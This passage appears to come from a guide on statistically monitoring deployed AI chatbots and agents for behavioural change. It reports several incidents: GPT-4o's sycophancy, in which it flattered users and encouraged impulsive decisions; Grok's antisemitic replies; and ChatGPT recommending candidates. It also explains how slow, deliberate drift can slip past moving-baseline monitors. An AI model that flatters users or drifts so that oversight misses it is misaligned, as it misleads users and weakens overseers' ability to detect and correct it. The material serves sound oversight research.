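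That contrast is weaker than the *p*-values suggest. A significant result for public health and a non-significant one for politics do not show that the two differ. With 13 steps and no real association, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.21, and the difference between two independent correlations has a standard error of about 0.30. The gap between public health (0.51) and politics (0.34) is 0.17, or roughly 0.6 standard errors. Even the gap of 0.50 between public health and candy is only about 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. This calculation is approximate because the three correlations share the same agents and dates, but it does not support the claim that public health differed from politics.

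A better comparison is to subtract the movement on the other questions from the movement on the public-health questions at each step. Bridgeford and Helm plot this difference for the group test. It is positive during the pandemic window and disappears outside it, which is more persuasive than comparing *p*-values. But they report no significance test for the difference, and the plot has only 13 steps.

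The clustering of the four strongest steps is also hard to evaluate. If all 13 steps were interchangeable, four steps chosen in advance would have a 1 in 715 chance of being the top four. But neighbouring steps share a date and may share a cause, so large movements could easily come in runs. There are 10 ways to choose four consecutive steps out of 13, so if the four largest movements always came in a run, they would fall in the pandemic window by chance about one time in ten. The true probability probably lies between these two figures.

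In a summary for the conference, Bridgeford and Helm write that the shifts clustered around the onset of COVID-19. But the correlation uses closeness to April 2021, a year after the pandemic reached the United States, so steps ending in April 2020 and April 2022 count as equally close. It therefore supports a claim about the pandemic period as a whole, but not about its onset.

A gradual slowdown could also produce part of the correlation. The series begins two and a half years before April 2021 and ends three and a half years after it, so the steps furthest from that date all come late in the series. If the agents' movements had become smaller with each step, even without a pandemic, the rank correlation would still be about 0.3, close to the figure for general politics.

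One reason to expect such a slowdown is that the collection of tweets only grows, so each half-year adds a smaller share to it. If a member has tweeted at a steady rate since January 2016 and new tweets are as likely to be relevant as old ones, the chance that a new tweet enters the top two for a given question falls from about 33 per cent in the first step to 11 per cent in the last. Members also began to post much less around spring 2022, just as the pandemic window closed. Helm and colleagues, who built the database, connect this drop with the platform's move into private ownership.

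A slowdown in new tweets should also affect the candy questions, yet their correlation was close to zero. The slowdown is therefore unlikely to explain the whole public-health result, although it may have affected topics differently. If members rarely tweet about candy, for instance, a drop in their total output might hardly change which tweets the program retrieves for those questions.

### How far the causal reading holds

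Bridgeford and Helm argue that the pandemic caused the changes in the public-health answers. They note that COVID-19 arose independently of what members of Congress thought, so the agents' opinions could not have caused it. The changes came at the right time and were concentrated in the public-health answers rather than in the answers to the two control sets. The result also fits other research that found shifts in political opinion during the pandemic. They argue that these features together support a causal interpretation of the kind that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out for medicine in 1965.

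The argument is strongest in claiming that the tweets changed the answers. Bridgeford and Helm kept the model, instructions and questions the same and changed only the tweets. If the software worked the same way for every date, new tweets are the only plausible cause of a lasting change in the answers. This conclusion follows from the design of the system, so it doesn't depend on the control questions or the timing of the pandemic. But the design also built in part of the result, because the researchers supplied tweets from the pandemic and then found that answers to questions about public health had changed. They could have detected most of the change by logging the retrieved tweets, without questioning the model.

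That is valuable as a check on the method, because the researchers knew that the agents' sources had changed and their tests detected the effect from the answers alone. A study of a commercial agent would lack this advantage, because the provider could replace the model or edit its instructions in the same half-year. Bridgeford and Helm state that the method cannot identify which part of an agent changed.

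The pandemic and the tweets are also very likely linked, but the study does not separate the pandemic's effect from that of other events at the time. The two-year window includes the 2020 election and, near its midpoint, the change of president in January 2021. Members may well tweet differently about federal health policy when their own party takes the White House, and a quarter of the public-health questions concerned health policy and governance. The political questions should reflect some of this effect, but none of their four topics was health.

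The questions were also written with hindsight, which favoured the pandemic. One asked how perceptions of risk had influenced compliance with quarantine measures, which would have been an unusual question in 2018. Nobody chose a comparable event for the political questions and looked for a peak around its date. Part of the difference between the query sets may therefore come from how well each set matched the chosen window.

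It is even harder to conclude that the members' opinions changed. For the quarantine question, the agent for Brendan Boyle, a Pennsylvania Democrat, received a tweet from early in the pandemic that urged social distancing and recalled a disastrous parade in Philadelphia a century earlier. Its answer for April 2020 discussed COVID-19 deaths and people's willingness to follow health guidance. For 2018, it had no such tweet. Its answers could have changed a great deal just because Boyle had a new subject to tweet about, even if he had not changed his mind about anything.

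Some evidence suggests that agents of this type resemble the people they imitate. Helm and colleagues built similar agents from a different model, Llama 3 8B, and had them complete the beginnings of real tweets. For 16 of 100 members, a statistical classifier was no better at telling the agent's tweets from real ones than at telling two sets of real tweets apart. The researchers also used agents' answers about 13 bills to predict how members had voted, with a median accuracy of 87 per cent, compared with 62 per cent when they used only the retrieved tweets. Still, completing a tweet or predicting a vote is different from tracking a change of opinion over time, and official tweets are only part of what a politician says.

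Bridgeford and Helm acknowledge that they studied one system and one event. The 99 agents share a model and a set of questions and all went through the same pandemic, so they are not 99 independent tests of its effect. Adding agents for another hundred members of Congress would make the average movement at each step more precise, but the study would still cover only one pandemic and 13 steps.

To get better evidence of whether the pandemic tweets caused the peak, the researchers could remove every tweet that mentions the pandemic, let the program retrieve the next most relevant ones and put the public-health questions to the agents again. If the peak disappeared, the pandemic tweets would be its cause. If it remained, something else in the members' tweets, such as the change of president, would be a more likely cause. To control for having fewer tweets, the researchers could also remove an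 equal number of unrelated tweets from the same months in a separate run. Each run would take about 42 hours on the hardware that Bridgeford and Helm used.

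## Working out what caused a change and whether it matters

Bridgeford and Helm ran their congressional agents themselves, so they could remove the pandemic tweets and ask the questions again. Someone monitoring a commercial product can't do that. They know that the answers changed between two dates and that an event took place in that period, but other things usually happened too. Between 23 October and 9 November 2026, for example, Anthropic edited its apps' instructions twice, while OpenAI updated the model behind the free version of ChatGPT and added live vote counts from the midterms. A change that appears after election day could come from the election, one of these updates or the monitor itself.

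### Checks to run, cheapest first

The easiest check uses answers from before the event. If the share of answers that cite a government website had been falling by two points a week since September, the election isn't needed to explain another two-point fall in election week. A researcher can also run the same test on an earlier date, as if the event had happened then. The reduced design has four pairs of runs before the vote, which allows three such comparisons. If they show changes as large as the one at the election, the election is a poor explanation for that change.

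Control questions come next. Those on unrelated topics can rule out a general change, but not a new election safeguard.

A comparison system is one that the suspected cause could not have affected. Rival chatbots are often a poor choice because their makers respond to the same election. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to handle the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes three companies' measures for the same vote. An open model with web search, run on the researcher's own hardware, is more useful. Its weights and instructions stay fixed, so if its answers change in the same way as ChatGPT's, new documents are enough to explain the change.

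Provider records, such as release notes, status pages and published system prompts, can show that something else changed in the same week, but they are often late. In September 2025, Anthropic's incident log *Model output quality* (2025) added another model to its list of those affected by a fault that had begun in late August. Researchers should therefore check the records again a few weeks after the event.

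The most demanding check is to rerun the questions with one component held fixed. A researcher who saved the sources behind the old answers can put them into an API prompt and ask the question again, then repeat this with the new sources. If the old sources produce the old kind of answer and the new sources produce the new kind, the sources explain the change. The API differs from the app, so this is evidence about a similar agent rather than the same one. Researchers can isolate other components in the same way by switching off search or memory, or by requesting an older dated version of the model.

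### Difference-in-differences

Control questions can also supply a number. The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the change on the control questions from the change on the event questions:

effect = (event questions after − event questions before) − (control questions after − control questions before)

In this invented example, a monitor records how often an agent cites a government website:

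| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election questions | 60% | 40% | −20 points |
| Questions about passports and taxes | 50% | 45% | −5 points |

The estimated effect is −20 − (−5), or −15 points. Subtracting the −5 removes the part of the drop that came from the agent citing government websites less often in general.

The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the event, the election answers would have changed by the same 5 points as the others. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but the assumption is more plausible if answers to the two groups of questions changed by similar amounts earlier, from September to October.

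The estimate also depends on whether trends are compared in percentage points or in proportions. A general change might have removed a tenth of all such citations rather than 5 points. The election share would then have fallen to 54 per cent on its own, and the estimated effect would be −14 points, nearly the same as with a 5-point fall. But if an agent names a candidate in only 1 per cent of its answers, that rate can't fall by 5 points, so it makes no sense to assume parallel trends in percentage points.

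Subtracting one noisy change from another also adds noise. For a behaviour that occurs half the time, comparing two runs in the reduced design could detect a change of about 11 percentage points, but with difference-in-differences the change would have to be about 20 points, because each run has only 150 control answers. Pooling all eight runs before the vote and all six after it lowers the difference-in-differences threshold to about 8 points, if the answers are independent and nothing else varies between runs.

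Above all, the method removes only changes that affect both groups equally. If the provider switches off an election safeguard the day after the vote, the estimate will include the whole effect of that decision.

### A longer series from 2024

Data from the 2024 presidential election show how the method can mislead. Cen and colleagues questioned 12 models from 23 July to 12 November. Eight had no internet access, so campaign news could not reach them, but their answers still shifted abruptly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. Only the October shift, in GPT-4o, has a known cause.

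Around 24 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers changed on questions the campaign might affect but not on questions it should not affect. On 24 September, for instance, the model declined to predict how people with different incomes would vote. The next day it declined again, but added that poorer voters may lean Democratic and richer ones Republican. A difference-in-differences analysis would have attributed the change to the campaign, but the model had no access to news, and the researchers had requested a fixed checkpoint.

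Cen and colleagues conclude that something in the system changed. They suggest that developers may sometimes adjust safeguards in response to debates or scandals, in which case the campaign would be an indirect cause. The cause could also be a small technical change unrelated to the campaign. When a question asks for a prediction, the model can either refuse or speculate, and a small update can change which it does. A question about the date of the election doesn't present that choice, so the same update might affect answers to the two groups of questions differently, which would violate the parallel trends assumption.

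Cen and colleagues also compared the words that models associated with each candidate before and after 5 August, when Kamala Harris became the Democratic nominee. Joe Biden's share fell for every trait except "incompetent". They state that this is not a causal analysis. The averages combine models with and without internet access, and the later period runs until 12 November, so it includes all three abrupt shifts and the election.

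The comparison between models with and without search was also flawed, because the researchers cut off every answer after 128 tokens to save money. Models with search often began by restating the question and reached the limit before answering it, which made their answers look artificially alike. This is probably why Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search did not seem to shift when the version without search did. GPT-4o with search appeared to change on both groups of questions in mid-October, when more of its answers were cut off. Tracking the share of cut-off answers separately would have revealed the problem immediately.

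### The Princeton audit before and after the midterms

The Princeton audit, by contrast, used real people's accounts, but on only two occasions. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, Princeton CITP recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting intentions, which the researchers did not pass on to ChatGPT. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local election news. Each participant asked every question twice with memory on and twice with it off.

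Two AI judges from different companies, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). Each judge received a participant's four answers to a question together, in random order, without being told which had used memory. Between 11 and 14 November, the researchers repeated the experiment with 167 users in the same states.

| | Before the vote | After the vote |
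|---|---|---|
| Voting-advice answers that recommended a candidate | 2 of 576 (0.3%) | 34 of 616 (5.5%) |
| Those with memory on / off | 2 / 0 | 17 / 17 |
| Voting-advice answers that cited Democracy Works | 78% | none |
| All answers that cited Ballotpedia, an election reference site | 38% | 10% |
| Average length, all answers | 731 words | 631 words |
| Average length, voting advice | 506 words | 377 words |
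| Distance from neutral, voting advice | 0.60 points | 0.76 points |
| Distance from neutral, all answers | 0.71 points | 0.66 points |

Before the vote, a participant in Texas who cared most about the cost of living typically got a list of the candidates' positions and no recommendation. Afterwards, one answer about corporate corruption named the Democrat, James Talarico, as the closest match, then listed only his positions in a table. Most of the recommendations favoured Democrats.

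Princeton CITP found that personalisation changed little. Turning memory on shifted the slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than ordinary variation before the vote and by 0.16 after it. The pull towards the user's own party fell from 0.10 to 0.08 standard deviations, and the later figure was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). Half of the 34 recommendations came with memory on and half with it off, so their cause did not depend on ChatGPT's memory.

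Voting advice moved 0.16 points further from neutral, while answers as a whole moved 0.05 points closer, so a rough difference-in-differences calculation from the published averages gives an effect of 0.21 points. The average slant on a set of repeated news questions was also almost the same in both rounds, at about −0.9. A general change in ChatGPT's tone, or in how the judges used the scale, is therefore unlikely to explain the shift in voting advice.

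The counts are less certain than they look, because answers from one user are not independent. If all 1,192 voting-advice answers were independent, chance would produce a difference this large less than one time in a million. But 576 answers from 160 people is just under four each, which suggests that each person asked one voting-advice question four times. If ChatGPT always treated the same person's question in the same way, nine people could account for all 34 recommendations. Chance would produce a difference between nine of 167 users and two of 160 about 6 per cent of the time. The correct probability is probably well between these two figures. Princeton has the data to settle this by shuffling whole users, rather than single answers, between the two rounds. The researchers describe both rounds as preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

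### Explanations other than the end of the election

The most serious alternative explanation is the switch to the past tense. ChatGPT may treat "Who should I vote for?" as a request for voting advice and "Who should I have voted for?" as a harmless question about the past. Princeton CITP considers both explanations plausible. Difference-in-differences can't separate them, because the wording of the questions under study changed at the same time as the date.

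The switch to the past tense might also explain the missing citations, since registration deadlines are of little use in answering a question about an election that is already over. Alternatively, OpenAI may have switched off its arrangement with Democracy Works after the vote. The arrangement was partly seasonal. Democracy Works (2026) presented it as a way to provide reliable information ahead of the midterms, and OpenAI announced on 20 October that it was live in the United States.

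The loss of these citations may have led to the recommendations, although Princeton CITP says it can't show this. In the first round, 127 voting-advice answers, or about 22 per cent, did not cite Democracy Works. If a missing citation were enough to produce recommendations at the later rate of 5.5 per cent, about seven of those answers should have contained one, but the entire first round had only two. If the answers were independent, two or fewer would occur about 3 per cent of the time, so the missing citation is probably not the whole explanation. The integration may still have affected answers that did not cite it.

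A model update could also have caused the change. On 29 October, two days before the first round, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). The new version's answers to OpenAI's health questions were about 12 per cent shorter. The update can explain the difference between the rounds only if some accounts received it later, so that part of the first round used the old version. The 14 per cent fall in average length between the rounds would fit this explanation, but we would also expect shorter answers about a finished race. Subscribers to the Plus and Pro plans kept their main model, so they can serve as a comparison group. If recommendations rose as much among them as among free users, the update did not cause the rise.

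Finally, the two rounds may have included different people, and a few unusual accounts could affect the result when so few answers contain a recommendation. The equal split between memory on and memory off makes users' histories an unlikely cause. The judges may also have been more likely to label a sentence a recommendation when the question was in the past tense. Two people could read all 36 answers at issue, along with a sample of the others, in an afternoon.

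### A follow-up that would separate tense from date

A researcher can still separate most of the effect of the wording from that of the date by asking both versions of the question after the vote:

| Question asked after the vote | If the past tense caused the rise | If the end of the election caused it |
|---|---|---|
| "Who should I have voted for in the 2026 Senate race in Texas?" | about 5.5% recommend | about 5.5% recommend |
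| "Who should I vote for in the 2026 Senate race in Texas?" | almost none recommend | about 5.5% recommend |

The present-tense question also has the same wording as the one asked before the vote, so wording can't explain any difference between the two results. But once the polls have closed, ChatGPT may just reply that the election is over. The researcher should count those replies separately.

To distinguish 0.3 from 5.5 per cent with 80 per cent power, the researcher needs roughly 165 independent answers for each wording. If each user gives *m* answers and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

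1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With four answers per user and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so each wording needs about 410 answers from 103 users. Collecting one answer each from 165 users would be more efficient. The researcher should randomly assign each user only one wording and record the user's ChatGPT plan.

Researchers can no longer collect one combination, the past-tense question asked before the midterms. Before the next national election, a team should therefore start asking about the coming race in the present tense and the 2026 race in the past tense, along with a version that makes sense at any date, such as "Which candidate fits my priorities better?" It should repeat the questions on several dates before and after the vote. If ChatGPT recommends candidates for a finished race while another election is approaching, its restraint depends on which race the question is about, not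 on whether an election is near.

### When the provider disclosed the cause

In several cases, companies later explained why their systems had changed. None of the four main faults below began with an external event, although outsiders could easily have linked them to one.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI removed much of the problem by editing the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April, and began to restore the old version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback.

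OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update that combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI believes they weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. One of the changes added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably amplified the shift. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and describes no test that removed one change at a time. Restoring the old version gave good evidence that the update was at fault, but didn't show which part was responsible. A successful repair can also point to the wrong component, since editing the instructions reduced a fault that came from training.

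On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. According to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the cause was a code change at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, which had brought back old instructions. An outsider might well have blamed the update that Elon Musk had announced a few days earlier, which he said would make Grok's answers significantly better. Grok's developer, xAI, removed parts of the instructions one at a time (ablation) and identified three responsible passages. One was an instruction to match the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, which led it to reinforce hate speech in the same thread.

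The faulty version was live for 16 hours, from Monday night to Tuesday afternoon, so a monitor that ran only on Wednesdays and Thursdays would have missed it. Even during those hours, testing each question in isolation might have missed much of the behaviour, because it depended partly on other people's posts.

The incident then affected Grok through web search. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that when someone asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". New documents did change the agent's answers in this case, but the agent's own behaviour had helped to create them, so this wasn't an external event in the strict sense. xAI fixed the problem by changing Grok's instructions, while the meme stayed online.

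Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025. From 5 August, the company sent 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, and on 29 August a routine change in how it distributed traffic made the problem much worse. On 25 August, a configuration error caused some models to insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Another change that week triggered a fault in the software that selects the next word.

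Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to the traffic change because it considered the change routine. Its evaluations had also missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An outsider with access through several platforms could have compared their answers, and a decline only on Anthropic's own service would have pointed to its servers instead of the model. The character fault did not affect Claude on Amazon's or Google's platforms, and misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and below 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

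Misrouted users also tended to return to the same faulty server, so one user could get many bad answers while another saw nothing wrong. A monitor that relied on one account could have greatly overestimated or underestimated the problem.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its programming agent, Claude Code, and related products. On 4 March 2026, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Because each change affected different users at different times, together they looked like a general decline in quality.

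The API was unaffected, which helped Anthropic rule out the model and servers. The short-answer instruction had passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic found its effect only when it removed lines of the system prompt one by one and used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a drop of 3 per cent. Any monitor that started a new session for every question would have missed the reasoning bug.

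These explanations deserve some caution, because they come from companies with a reputation to protect. For instance, Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand, and outsiders can't verify this. But unlike outsiders, the companies can change one component of the real system and leave the rest alone. Their accounts are most convincing where they report the result of such a test.

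### Deciding whether a change matters

A new answer may be a correct update, a change of style, a loss of accuracy or a cause of harm, and a single change to an agent can produce more than one of these. The October update to GPT-6 Luna made its answers shorter and less flattering, which many users may prefer. But Infobae reports that the updated model also made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on OpenAI's harder health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. The instruction to make Claude Code more concise changed its style and also made it slightly worse at programming.

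Statistical distance can't distinguish these cases. Energy distance is the same in both directions, so an update that introduces a fault and the update that later removes it produce the same number. The size of the distance isn't a reliable measure of harm either. If polls close at 8 pm, an answer that says 9 pm has almost the same embedding as the correct one but could cause someone to miss the vote. And if an agent's answers don't change at all when a new senator takes office, the distance is zero, but the agent is still naming the previous senator.

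Human reviewers can make these distinctions if they know what the correct answer was on the day the agent was asked. They should record separately whether an answer is correct, whether an error could lead someone to do something damaging, and whether only the style has changed. They can find out how common each problem is by reviewing a random sample as well as the answers a test flagged.

People's impressions are useful, but they can miss a real problem or suggest one that isn't there. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it because the company's automatic evaluations looked good and a small group of users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It had no evaluation for sycophancy, and approval ratings were a poor substitute because people tend to like agreement.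 Claude Code's users noticed a real problem before the company's tests detected it. Fortune (2026) reports that some had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool unusable for complex engineering. Complaints are a good reason to investigate, but people also become harder to please over time, as votes on Chatbot Arena show.

Outcome measures record what happens to people or their work after they receive an answer, such as whether the code runs, whether a voter registers in time, or how users cope with a change. They can reveal harm from a change that looks merely stylistic. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes a study in which some users of AI companions grieved when an update changed the companion's personality. A test of factual accuracy would not have detected that. Outcomes also have many other causes, so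 they need to be compared with earlier dates and comparison groups, just as the answers do.

How much the change in the Princeton result matters depends largely on what caused it. The 34 recommendations came after the polls had closed, so they could not influence anyone's vote in that race. If ChatGPT started recommending candidates because the election was over, it had refrained for as long as a voter could act on the advice. If it did so because the questions were in the past tense, a voter could get a recommendation before voting by asking whom they should have voted for.

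## Keeping the monitor running: baselines, false alarms and re-testing

Several of the faults that companies later explained began without warning, so a monitor has to run regularly to catch them. But the more often it tests, the more false alarms it raises. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a weekly test of an agent that never changes has about a 93 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95^52). Testing more agents also produces more false alarms. At the same rate, testing 99 congressional agents over 13 intervals would produce about 64, even if none of the agents had changed.

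The 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm assumes that the tests are independent. They are not independent if the monitor compares every week's answers with the same baseline, because an unusual baseline affects every comparison. The chance is then lower, but false alarms tend to occur several weeks in a row, which makes them look like a lasting change. Collecting more answers for the baseline than for each weekly test reduces this problem.

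### Reducing false alarms

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. Dividing 5 per cent by 52 tests gives a threshold of about 0.00096 for each, which keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year to 5 per cent or less. However, the minimum detectable drift rises from 2.8 to about 4.1 standard errors, or from 11 to about 17 percentage points in the reduced design for a behaviour that occurs half the time. Restoring the original sensitivity would take more than twice as many answers. A permutation test also needs more than 1,000 shuffles, because 1,000 can't give a *p*-value below this threshold.

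With many agents, a researcher can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are false. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest. For 99 agents and a rate of 5 per cent, it finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest *p*-value is at most 0.05 × *k*/99, and reports a change in the *k* agents with the smallest *p*-values. If 20 agents have *p*-values below 0.01, it reports a change in all 20, because the threshold for the twentieth is 0.0101. Dividing the 5 per cent threshold by 99 would require each *p*-value to be below about 0.0005.

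About one of those 20 reports may be false, however, and the researcher won't know which. The reports are therefore acceptable for choosing which agents to examine, but they are weak grounds for a public claim about any one agent. The procedure also requires accurate *p*-values, so a researcher who uses Bridgeford and Helm's single-agent test should split the replicates. Because it needs all the *p*-values at once, it suits testing many agents on one date better than testing one agent every week.

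A third option is a test that remains valid whenever the researcher decides to stop. Richter and colleagues' betting test, for example, reports a change once its stake reaches 20. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) gives the general threshold for the evidence as 1 divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 20 for a rate of 5 per cent. The 5 per cent limit then covers the whole series of weekly checks, however long it runs.

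This protection usually reduces power or delays detection. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) notes that the loss of power is often substantial when the maximum sample size is fixed. In an experiment in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), the researchers gave a model harder questions from step 200 onwards. Its error risk passed the permitted level at step 280, but the alarm came only at about step 500, and an older method took until about step 530. A betting test can also take longer to detect a change the longer an agent has stayed the same. If the stake has shrunk to 0.1 during a year without drift, it has to grow 200-fold to reach the alarm threshold of 20. Restarting the test each year avoids this, but each restart brings a new 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

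A confirmation run is often the most efficient way to reduce false alarms. When a test detects a change, the researcher collects fresh answers and tests again, and counts the change only if both tests detect it. If the two tests are independent, this cuts the false-alarm rate from 5 to 0.25 per cent a week, which gives about a 12 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. False alarms on the first test would trigger an average of fewer than three extra runs a year. The second test also needs a fresh baseline sample, because reusing the first one raises the weekly rate to nearly 1 per cent when all samples are the same size.

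Requiring two positive results also makes the monitor miss more real changes. If each test has 80 per cent power, both will detect a change only 64 per cent of the time, so the confirmation run should be larger than the first. A second run can also miss a short fault. Grok's faulty instructions were live for 16 hours, so a confirmation run the next day might well have found nothing. Chauvin and colleagues' rule that a change must last at least four days has the same problem. A researcher should therefore save unconfirmed alarms and read the answers that triggered them.

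### Control charts

Some week-to-week change in behaviour is normal for an agent that reads the news. A control chart allows for this by comparing each new reading with the usual variation between earlier ones. The physicist Walter Shewhart developed the method for factories in the 1920s.

The researcher first chooses a statistic to monitor, such as the share of answers that cite a government website. Readings from a reference period supply a mean and a standard deviation, which set the limits:

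limits = mean ± *k* × standard deviation

Suppose the share averaged 60 per cent over 20 weeks, with a standard deviation of 3 points. With *k* = 3, the limits are 51 and 69 per cent, so a reading of 50 per cent raises an alarm. Because the readings come from different weeks, the standard deviation includes variation between servers and days.

If the readings are normally distributed and the researcher knows the true mean and standard deviation, limits set three standard deviations from the mean give a false alarm in about 0.27 per cent of readings. With weekly readings, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 13 per cent. Estimates of the mean and standard deviation from a short reference period are less reliable. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, by Helm and colleagues, gives a formula by which the false-alarm rate rises to about 0.9 per cent with only 20 reference readings.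 Widening the limits to about 3.5 standard deviations would bring it back to 0.27 per cent.

A chart that judges each reading separately is slow to detect a small but lasting change. After a rise of one standard deviation, a reading exceeds the upper limit only about once in 44 weeks. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small deviations. Each week, it updates a running total:

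new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + *z* − 0.5)

Here *z* is the reading's distance above the mean in standard deviations, and the 0.5 is an allowance that stops ordinary noise from accumulating. After the same rise, the total grows by about 0.5 a week and reaches a typical alarm threshold of 5 in about ten weeks. A second total, with the sign of *z* reversed, detects falls.

Readings from real agents rarely follow a standard statistical distribution, so setting the alarm threshold from data is safer. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes how to do this for a monitor that follows a conversation turn by turn. The researchers set each detector's threshold using only streams in which nothing changes. They choose the most sensitive threshold that keeps the chance of any false alarm over the whole stream within a set limit. Someone monitoring a commercial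 agent can approximate this by repeatedly resampling runs from a quiet period.

### Fixed and moving baselines

A fixed baseline uses the same reference period throughout. A moving baseline uses the most recent readings, such as those from the past 20 weeks, and recalculates the limits each time.

Helm and colleagues compared the two in a simulation of five agents that could learn from one another. The agents used GPT-4o mini and had 50 questions between them. Forty of the answers never changed, and each of the other ten had a 4 per cent chance of changing at every step. Each agent started with the answers to a different share of the questions. When an answer changed, only the agent that had started with that question received the new answer, and the others had to ask.

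The agents had to keep learning to stay accurate. Those that stuck with their first answers soon got only about 20 per cent of the changing questions right, while those that favoured recent information did much better. At each step, the researchers used the same kind of map as in the congressional study to summarise all the agents' answers as one number, which they plotted on a control chart.

With a fixed baseline from steps 100 to 300, the readings gradually drifted below the lower limit and kept raising alarms, although the agents were only learning new facts. With a moving baseline of the previous 200 steps, the limits moved with the readings, and most readings stayed within them. Helm and colleagues conclude that a system that learns needs a moving baseline to keep the false-alarm rate reasonable.

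The simulation is a clear illustration but limited evidence about real products, because it compares baselines in only one small system, where every agent runs on the same model. The researchers also drew the map after the simulation had finished, so each reading depended partly on later answers. A live monitor would have to fix the map in advance.

A moving baseline also has a serious weakness, because it gradually absorbs any lasting change. If an agent's readings jump by two standard deviations and stay there, a 20-week baseline will have moved halfway to the new level after ten weeks and all the way after 20. From then on, the chart is no more likely to raise an alarm than if nothing had happened. CUSUM has the same weakness if its mean and standard deviation come from a moving window.

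Gradual change may never stand out. If the average reading rises by 0.02 standard deviations a week, each new reading is expected to be only 0.21 standard deviations above its baseline, because the previous 20 readings are one to 20 weeks old, or 10.5 weeks on average (10.5 × 0.02 = 0.21). The table also converts the distances to percentage points, using the standard deviation of 3 points from the example above.

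| Week | Distance from the fixed baseline | Distance from the previous 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 standard deviation (3 points) | 0.21 (0.6 points) |
| 150 | 3 standard deviations (9 points) | 0.21 (0.6 points) |
| 250 | 5 standard deviations (15 points) | 0.21 (0.6 points) |

After 250 weeks, the share of answers that cite a government website would have risen from 60 to 75 per cent, but the chart with the moving baseline would hardly have raised more alarms than for an unchanged agent. With a fixed baseline, a CUSUM chart would probably have raised an alarm within the first year, and nearly every reading would now be outside the limits. With the moving baseline, the CUSUM total has no tendency to grow, because the weekly difference of 0.21 stays below the allowance of 0.5. Helm and colleagues show that deliberately slow change can go unnoticed in the same way, and suspect that no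 monitor can both adapt to legitimate change and detect every such case.

A monitor should keep a fixed reference alongside the moving baseline. An alarm against the moving baseline points to a sudden change that needs checking now. If the alarm occurs only against the fixed reference, this suggests that small changes have added up, and someone should compare current answers with those from the reference period. If the change is legitimate, the researcher can start a new fixed reference, but should record the reason and keep the old answers.

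The moving baseline should exclude readings from confirmed faults. A single reading six standard deviations from the mean would widen the limits of a 20-week chart by about two-thirds until that reading dropped out of the window.

Choosing a suitable statistic can also prevent many alarms about legitimate change. For example, the share of answers that are correct on the day they are given should stay level as long as the agent keeps up with the news, so a fixed baseline is much easier to maintain.

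Moving baselines work well for finding abrupt changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin et al. checked 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months and compared their test results with a running mean and standard deviation over 100 samples. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three were in models with published weights, which users might expect to be more stable. The researchers asked two providers about suspected changes. Both declined to give details, but one, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

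### The same test thirteen months later

Over a longer period, the model itself may become unavailable. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how models treated fictional start-up founders in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, using 248,400 API calls in total. Each model read a business pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. Each comparison over time used the same pitch but varied the founder's name and university.

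By September 2026, only one of the four original models, a date-stamped version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under its old name through the same service. Of the other three, two had been shut down, and Together AI had withdrawn one from the service Facchini used. The prompts were identical in both years.

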